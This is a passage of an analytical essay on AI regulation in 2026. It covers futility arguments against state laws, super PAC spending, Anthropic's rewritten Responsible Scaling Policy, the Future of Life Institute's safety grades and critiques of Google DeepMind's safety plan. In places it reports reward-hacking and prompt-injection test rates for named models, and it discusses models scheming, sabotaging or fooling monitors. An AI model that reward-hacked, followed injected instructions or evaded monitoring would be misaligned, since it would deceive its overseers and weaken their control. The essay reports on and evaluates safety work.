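The complaint is also weaker for frontier AI than for online safety. Utah's failed bill had the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53, and the same deadline for reporting incidents. The FRONTIER Act also uses that computing threshold. A developer might have to send similar reports to several offices, but it would rarely have to break one law to obey another. Butler thought courts could settle any direct conflicts under ordinary preemption law, while Congress matched the strongest state protections.

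Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions, and it would be a reason to worry about the cost of state laws even if those laws worked perfectly.

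### What Hirschman meant by futility

Hirschman described the futility thesis as the argument that a reform only touches the surface of society while something deeper decides the outcome. One of his examples is Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto's argument that giving everyone the vote would change little because a small elite always rules. Someone can argue this way without defending the elite. Similarly, someone can admit that AI is dangerous and still oppose a safety law because they think competition between countries or the nature of bureaucracy will defeat it.

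Hirschman thought people usually declare a reform futile too soon. They treat its first disappointments as proof that nothing can work, and don't consider that governments might learn and correct their mistakes. A law that makes developers report incidents might do little in its first year, but legislators could use the reports to decide what to require in the second.

He also noticed that the futility thesis is hard to reconcile with the claim that reform will backfire, because the first implies that society barely responds to reform and the second that it reacts violently. Opponents of AI laws often make both arguments. A law can be both expensive and useless, for example if companies spend millions on paperwork that nobody reads. But a critic who says that a law will cripple American AI and do nothing for safety has to explain why it would change companies' behavior so much but barely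 affect the danger.

### If China would build it anyway

The moratorium's supporters, the White House and AI companies all appealed to foreign competition. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the White House that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. At a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and added that authoritarian regimes were using AI for military and surveillance purposes.

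These statements, which Abiri quotes, are mostly about the damage regulation might do to the United States. Google argues almost the opposite of futility, that policy decides the race. To get a futility argument, we have to add that the same dangerous systems would appear in China or elsewhere, so an American law would leave the world no safer.

That could be true, but it requires more than the existence of a determined rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and everyone else has an independent 10% chance. The chance that somebody causes one is

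1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%.

Suppose American developers have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and everyone else has a 10% chance, for a total risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. If an American law halves the risk from American developers and has no effect on anyone else, the total falls to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, so the law would be worth having even if China went ahead. It would do no good if it moved so much work abroad that the risk from everyone else doubled to 20%, because the total would return to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. It would also do very little if the rest of the world were almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway. Opponents of a law therefore need evidence about how much development would move abroad and how much more dangerous it would be there.

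Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions. The first is that a lead gained by deregulating would last, but he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows innovation substantially, but he cites a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. The third is that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure. He thinks racing makes every country less secure, by spreading tools for making biological weapons and pushing developers to deploy systems they can't control.

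His case against the race is good, but his evidence that the gap is shrinking also supports the argument that regulation is futile. If China can match American systems within months, restraint in America alone won't prevent dangerous systems for long. Slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too if they are copying American systems, but perhaps not if they could make the same advances by themselves. The evidence on environmental rules also applies less well to AI, because a six-month delay may matter more to an AI developer than to a steelworks.

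### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at the Foundation for American Innovation. The head of CeSIA said Ball opposed regulation because he had a low opinion of the US government. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball based his opposition more on how little anyone yet knows about AI. He took the technology seriously, putting the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%.

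Ball thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding when people see a problem and want something done. He also thinks it takes more confidence to impose a view of the future on millions of people than to act on it privately. Nobody knows, for instance, whether AI companies will end up like utilities or like Standard Oil, or whether future models will learn by updating their weights as they work, and these possibilities call for different rules.

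Ball opposes regulating on a guess because early rules are hard to undo. He worries, for example, about one AI company becoming worth $50 trillion. Open models might prevent this by spreading power more widely, but a law written to stop rogue AI could destroy them. He concedes that open models may turn out to be terrible, and says government should take only small steps for now because of this uncertainty. He also expects interest groups to capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs from competition, as he thinks they have already used laws that block AI mental health services.

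Most of this is an argument that bad regulation would do harm, which Hirschman would distinguish from futility. Ball accepts many laws he thinks would help. He favours transparency requirements and whistleblower protections because they are useful in almost any future. He would have regulators supervise AI companies as they supervise banks, and choose which companies to cover by their research spending instead of the computing power used for each model. He opposed SB 1047, but supported SB 53 after seeing what the new reasoning models could do.

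Ball comes closest to the futility argument on biological weapons. He told Wiblin that government can't fundamentally stop someone who wants to build an open model for making them, and that trying to guarantee prevention would require massive intrusion into private life. He still recommended several imperfect defences: monitoring how people use AI, screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and making vaccines quickly. Someone might evade the screening by splitting an order between suppliers, but would then have to get past the other defences.

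A loophole doesn't make a law futile, because other defences can stop some of the attempts that get through it. If three independent defences each stop half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight gets past all three.

Ball's case for waiting is strongest when the first disasters are small enough to learn from. After a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, a government can still act to protect others, but it may get no chance to act after a takeover or an engineered pandemic. Ball partly concedes this, since he thinks government is better placed than markets to deal with catastrophic risks. Waiting can also lock in bad arrangements, because a company worth $50 trillion would be very hard to regulate. Developers who release a dangerous model are also imposing their guess about the future on millions of people. These objections justify acting earlier than Ball might like on the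 worst risks, but they don't justify every bill that claims to address those risks.

### When slowness is a reason to keep state laws

The belief that government is too slow doesn't obviously favour preemption. At the December debate, Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Congress is slow, but by CCIA's count states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them. The states acted in time, though many of the bills may have been bad. Someone who thinks Congress can't keep up should want states to keep legislating, unless they think the states are doing more harm than good.

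### The political action committees

Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, joined the dispute over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, funded partly by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost it after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him.

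NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills.

Leading the Future argued from competition and innovation more than futility. Its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of an "enormous opportunity to continue leading the world in AI" in a statement quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. After the election its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation couldn't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. His point concerns the difficulty of passing a law, and doesn't imply that the law would fail once passed. The group had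 also spent millions on Senate races, so it had some influence over where those votes might come from.

### Do opponents of regulation cite safety researchers?

None of the statements above uses safety researchers' pessimism as proof that law is hopeless, which is the use that critics of minimal plans fear. Trump, Vance, Schruers, Moffatt and Hunt appealed to American leadership, cost, conflicting rules and Senate vote counts. Ball expected government to govern AI badly for his own reasons. Lofgren and Eshoo made their point about downloading models from other states without relying on safety researchers.

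Abiri cites AI 2027 to argue for regulation. He takes from it that leaked model weights can wipe out the safety advantage of being ahead, and that governments have less time for arms control as a race speeds up.

Opponents of regulation may have quoted safety researchers in private, and public statements by a few prominent people can't rule that out. But opponents don't need those quotes to argue that regulation is futile. A lobbyist can argue that Washington is slow by pointing to Congress, and most voters will find that sufficient evidence. The public statements would probably have been the same if Hobbhahn had never written that he expected no major legislation.

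### An unlikely law can still be a useful one

"Government will probably not act in time" is a claim about how likely a law is, so it is not evidence about whether government action would help. For example, a town may be unlikely to build a flood wall before spring even if the wall would hold back the river.

In the earlier calculation, q was the chance of strong government action, n the takeover risk without it and w the risk with it. Pessimism about government means q is small, while futility means w is nearly as large as n. With the earlier figures of n = 45% and w = 7%, each extra percentage point in q lowers overall risk by 0.38 points, whether q starts at 5% or at 50%. If there were an even chance that the law would arrive too late to have any effect, the benefit would fall to 0.19 points, which might still be worth a lot of work. A low q may mean that each point is harder to gain,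 but that is a reason to weigh the effort against other projects, as Akash wanted Hobbhahn to do.

The two claims can still have a common cause. If Congress is slow because few of its members understand AI, it may also write a bad law, so a low q is some evidence of a high w. The remedy might be to hire people who understand AI, or to copy a state law that already works. A law that comes too late for the first dangerous system may still affect later ones, if people can still enforce it.

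## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy

While Congress and the White House tried to stop states from regulating AI, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to stop training models that the company couldn't make safe. Anthropic gave slow government action as one of its reasons. California's SB 53 didn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify when developers must stop training.

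### The old commitment

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Each capability level had its own set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, mainly protects against people with modest resources who want help making chemical or biological weapons. If a model became too capable for the safeguards Anthropic had ready, the company was supposed to pause, whatever other developers did.

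This worked for ASL-3. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that the policy had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous content, and that it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Anthropic had left the higher levels mostly undefined.

The commitment was also less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could revise it without anyone else's agreement. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company changed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated the safeguards, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the change did not affect the risk much because so few employees could steal a model.

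### What Anthropic will do alone

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
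| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and suggest policies to governments | Meet a higher standard, probably including level 4 on RAND's security scale |
| Sabotage the organisations that rely on it | Report on its models' capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | Argue convincingly that AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
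| Automate the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test models' alignment | Argue convincingly that neither hostile states, nor insiders, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. It makes no such prediction for AI that can automate research, and says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Hobbhahn had treated level 4 security as a minimum by the time AI could replace a top researcher. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to reach it itself.

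Anthropic added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. If a report leaves out important information and covers a model that can automate research, outside experts have to review the full version.

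If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because other companies are creating similar risks anyway, it also has to write a report that compares its safeguards with theirs. The report must describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation, which could remove this reason for going ahead. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, both have to approve the report.

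### When Anthropic would still pause

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good.

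That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to pause in this case, where a law binding every developer would help most. This may well be the usual case, if Kokotajlo's audience was right to expect a lead of about three months. With a lead that short, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else would soon catch up.

Some readers evidently thought version 3.0 ruled out other pauses, and in April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. But Anthropic would be free to pause without a policy, and saying it would consider pausing doesn't commit it to do so.

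The revisions also changed which models count as highly capable. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically sped up AI progress. That speed-up must make progress at least twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. If better chips and algorithms normally multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the speed would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

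AI could therefore double the pace of research without triggering either promise, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic says so explicitly, explaining that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding comes close to meeting one of the two comparisons but doesn't measure the other.

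Some later changes made the policy stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review and has to approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. Anthropic now has to show the complete Risk Report to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. None of the four revisions between April and July restored the old commitment, and a quick search found no later version by early December.

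### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic had hoped that its capability levels would help persuade governments. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to ask for similar rules elsewhere. But the test results were ambiguous, which left Anthropic with a weak case to take to officials. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

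The company also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". It wrote that "government action on AI safety has moved slowly" and that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. But it still called effective government involvement "both necessary and achievable", though proving to be a long-term project, so it wasn't making the futility argument. Anthropic was therefore predicting and planning for little regulation in the near future, without endorsing it.

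Finally, some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A commenter on Hobbhahn's plan had made a similar point. A law that only ordered companies to reach level 5 wouldn't be enough, because they would also need the government's expertise.

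Anthropic's main reason in the policy itself is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

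As with a law that binds only American developers, whether a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world less safe depends on how much it would raise the risk from other developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and all other developers together have an independent 20% chance. The total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%. If Anthropic stops and nobody else changes, the total falls to 20%. Stopping increases the total only if it raises the risk from the others above 24%, perhaps because they lose the benefit of Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect.

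The same numbers also support Anthropic's claim that binding every developer would achieve far more than pausing alone, even if Anthropic was wrong that pausing alone could backfire. A pause by Anthropic alone would leave most of the risk in place, while a law that halved the risk from every developer, including Anthropic, would reduce the total to 1 − 0.975 × 0.9, or about 12%.

### Broken promise or honest admission?

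Critics think Anthropic weakened its safety promise because no law backed it. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) describes the company as loosening its core principle in response to competition. It notes that Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which developers would compete to be safer, but that the company now suggested this hadn't happened.

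That criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic, which still counts some of the race as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish such documents. But the willingness to stop did not spread. Legislators copied the part of the policy that burdened companies least, as one would expect from the history of SB 53.

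Critics also fear that the rewrite will make weak promises seem normal. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it does not report a case of this happening. It also points out that the new reports and roadmaps still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

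On balance, though, GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. Anthropic similarly says that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Such a policy would still have looked like a promise to pause, and might have falsely reassured lawmakers.

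Anthropic applies the exposure argument to itself. Its Risk Reports have to describe any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, and the company hopes that publicising these gaps will lead to better policy. A developer's admission that it can't do enough is hard for other companies to dismiss. But the old commitment could have exposed the problem more forcefully. If Anthropic had halted training because it couldn't make a model safe, legislators would have heard about it, whereas few will read a Risk Report closely enough to notice a gap.

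Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, offered another explanation. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as telling Time that Anthropic believed it "needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with AI's capabilities. If so, a law could have made Anthropic's rivals pause too, but it wouldn't by itself have provided a way to determine which models were safe.

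Some evidence suggests that goals without hard commitments can still influence what a company does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was to match all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. However, Anthropic chose this goal and judged its own success, and a goal that required a sacrifice would be a better test.

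### What Anthropic wanted from governments

Anthropic wasn't arguing against regulation when it rewrote the policy. It had recently given $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the best way to carry out its recommendations was probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments were adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

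The federal government was pressing Anthropic to be less cautious. In the same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million contract unless the company removed limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic refused to allow AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between this dispute and the rewrite. The rewrite was probably not a response to Hegseth's ultimatum, because Anthropic had dated at least one of its roadmap goals 19 February, several days before it, and Painter had seen a draft.

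Anthropic's lobbying later in the year was harder to defend. In October, a federal bill it had drafted leaked. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Officials would struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent, because even Anthropic couldn't tell from its own tests whether its models were dangerous. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates objected.

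By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more: mandatory risk assessments, independent tests, and regulators who could block a model's release and its training or use inside a company (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He also opposed broad federal preemption (Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

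Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that one developer can pause briefly without a law or a binding promise, contrary to the impression Kaplan gave in February. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei thought the wait should be 60 to 90 days, so the company promised less than a quarter of his minimum, which shows how much less a company may do alone than it thinks necessary.

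### Who has cited the rewrite

The clearest use of the rewrite in a dispute over legislation came after the draft bill leaked. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the bill, which includes Anthropic's decision to abandon its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin was questioning Anthropic's character, and so whether its proposals deserved trust. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions that he thought showed the company's good faith, such as supporting SB 53 and delaying the release of the Mythos model.

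This is closer to the exposure argument than to reassurance, though Calvin used the broken promise to oppose one bill, not to argue for legislation in general. A limited search found no legislator, witness or campaign that cited the rewrite as evidence either that voluntary promises fail or that industry has safety under control. Hearing records may contain examples, but the rewrite would be an odd choice for a lobbyist trying to reassure people, since Anthropic says in it that one company can't keep the world safe.

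Calvin also complained that the Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document Anthropic uses to address SB 53's requirements, is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. If he is right, California may be unable to fine Anthropic for breaking its more ambitious promises, because the company didn't make them in the document that the law enforces. Legislators could close this gap by specifying what a framework must contain, including when a developer must stop.

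## Grading companies' safety plans to show that they fall short

The exposure argument works only if somebody shows lawmakers where companies' safety plans fail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to do this. The institute's Anthony Aguirre had earlier defended SB 1047 as a way to hold companies to their promises. The institute publishes letter grades for AI companies about twice a year, and the July 2026 edition covers nine companies from the United States, China and Europe.

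### Who gives the grades

Seven outside experts grade the companies as volunteers. Four are machine learning or computer science academics in North America: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The others are Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

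The institute's staff collect evidence from company policies, research papers, news reports and safety tests, and send each company a survey, which five of the nine returned. They sort the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert grades the domains they know about and decides which indicators matter most. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

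The existential safety domain has four indicators. The experts look at whether a company has published a credible strategy for preventing a catastrophe, whether it has controls to catch misalignment in the AI it uses internally, what safety research it publishes, and how much it helps outside researchers.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
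|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Small changes between editions mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. Between the editions, the institute also added a new expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work.

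The highest existential safety grade was a C- in the institute's written findings and a D+ on its scorecard, and both are bad. The experts gave companies some credit for research on how models work internally and for monitoring models' written reasoning, but objected that "detection is not prevention". That is a little harsh, since a monitor can prevent harm if it blocks an action in time, and Hobbhahn put monitoring among the measures he considered absolutely required. But a company that catches its AI scheming still has to decide what to do next, and in a close race it may be tempted to carry on.

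### What the institute wants from governments

The Future of Life Institute hopes the grades will embarrass companies into improving and help policymakers tell "genuine safety measures from empty commitments". It addresses most of its written recommendations to companies, but some concern the law. It recommends that OpenAI make its danger thresholds enforceable by outsiders and notify the authorities when a model crosses one. It also recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

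The people behind the grades ask for more in interviews. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says companies feel trapped in a race that only binding standards for everyone can end. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, expects companies to keep taking back their promises. According to Krishan, the panel wants comprehensive AI safety legislation as soon as possible and a promise from companies to pause regardless of what their competitors do.

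Nong's main example was Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. She said the company would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same, but she left out its promise to wait when it has a clear lead.

A low grade can support different laws, depending on the reason for it. The institute points out that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind knows which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Legislators could require companies to fix both problems without waiting for new science. They can't do the same for existential safety if, as Nong says, no company has a concrete idea of how to keep self-improving AI under human control. A law that demanded an adequate plan would then amount to a ban until somebody came up with such a plan.

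The institute would welcome such a ban. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A legislator who wants only audits and whistleblower protection can use the governance grades without supporting a ban.

The grades for Chinese and European companies complicate the case for regulation. The European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation, yet its top AI company, Mistral, came last. This is weak evidence that regulation is futile, because Mistral is only one company and the grades largely reflect what companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute also reports that five American and British-American developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, which suggests that law changes what companies do.

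The experts had the opposite complaint about the Chinese companies, which mostly defer to their government. The institute describes this strategy for highly advanced AI as "complete passivity." It therefore regards neither regulation nor a company's own plan as a substitute for the other.

### Weaknesses in the method

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. A panel of sceptics might have given higher grades for existential safety, or refused to grade it. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also depend on cooperation with the institute itself, one on returning its survey and the other on endorsing the October 2025 statement. A company that is entirely open about its models could therefore lose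 marks for disagreeing with a ban on superintelligence.

The institute acknowledges other limits. It relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Hobbhahn made securing the weights one of his two minimum goals, so a company could get a good grade despite a failure that he expected to lead to catastrophe.

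Averaging can also hide a failing grade for existential safety. A company with an F in that domain and an A in the other five would score 20 / 6 = 3.33, a B+. That score may be reasonable for someone who cares equally about privacy, current harms and takeover, but it is a poor guide to takeover risk.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their model weights, and that its customers decide how to adapt the models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also objected to letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. Customers' control over the models is a fair reason not to expect Mistral to monitor every use, but it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't publish a safety framework or a plan for advanced AI.

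### Testing models instead of reading policies

Two other well-known ratings also judge companies mainly by what they publish. SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, ranks companies' safety frameworks. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch covers a wider range of practices, though he last updated it in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in grading safety frameworks, and it uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research in grading existential safety. Because of this overlap, agreement among all three ratings that a company is doing badly is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

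Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, instead runs the models through 17 sets of tests and measures how often they misbehave. One set looks for reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes to score well without really doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Another set hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to process. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts about 2.4% of the time against two other Google DeepMind models, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia.

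Open models did worse on the whole even when Gray Swan tested behaviour instead of paperwork, which partly answers Mistral's objection. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, thinks businesses that run an open model themselves want it to behave reasonably by default. Google DeepMind had both some of the best results and one of the worst, so a single grade for a company can obscure large differences in its results.

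Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. But it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it too has ties to the companies it rates.

A legislator would find it easier to write a failure rate into a law than a grade like D+. But Gray Swan can test only models that exist, and the existential safety grades are about whether companies could control much more powerful ones. Critics have to examine a company's plan to judge that.

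### Taking Google DeepMind's plan apart

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, argued that the safety plan Google DeepMind published in April 2025 falls short, though it was the best he knew of from any frontier developer. He listed eight conditions on which the plan depends and said there were many more. He argued that the whole plan fails if any of the eight is false, so it may well fail even if each condition is probably true.

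Suppose, with an invented number, that each condition has a 90% chance of holding and that they are independent. The chance that all eight hold is

0.9^8 ≈ 43%.

The result is sensitive to the guess. At 95% for each condition it would be 66%, and at 80% only 17%.

Independence is also unlikely, because the conditions may have common causes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI improves gradually. If it does, each condition has a 97% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 62% chance. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall (0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 62 = 90), but the chance that all eight hold is now

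0.8 × 0.97^8 + 0.2 × 0.62^8 ≈ 63%.

If eight conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold can be anywhere from 20%, if no two ever fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. Someone who quotes the 43% to a legislator should therefore present it as an illustration of how doubts add up, not as an estimate of the plan's chance of success.

A single condition can also be met in several ways. One condition on Dickens's list concerns a "bootstrapper", an AI that would help make later AI safe. That condition is met if people manage to align the bootstrapper, if they can easily spot that it is misaligned, or if it doesn't need to be aligned. Dickens recognises this, and says the number of conditions matters less than the chance that all of them hold.

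*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) also describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that doesn't pursue misaligned goals. The second, in case the first fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. If each defence worked 70% of the time and they failed independently, there would be a 9% chance that both fail. But a model clever enough to fool its trainers may also fool the monitor, which would make the second defence less useful when the first has failed.

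The plan may also help if only part of it works. Its measures against misuse, such as restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users, could stop a terrorist from getting help with a weapon even if its work on misalignment failed. If AI improves gradually, as the plan assumes, developers may discover that a method has failed while the AI is still too weak to do much harm, and then try another.

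### What the plan claims to cover

Shah and colleagues make limited claims for Google DeepMind's plan, which they call exploratory. It is meant for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they think could plausibly exist by 2030. It leaves new risks from superintelligence for later. Because there may be little time, they favour methods that developers can quickly add to existing training over methods that might offer firmer guarantees but might not be ready.

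They also admit gaps in what they do cover. For example, developers have not found a reliable way to remove a dangerous capability from a model. Testers can measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, but they need more research to turn this into an estimate of the overall risk.

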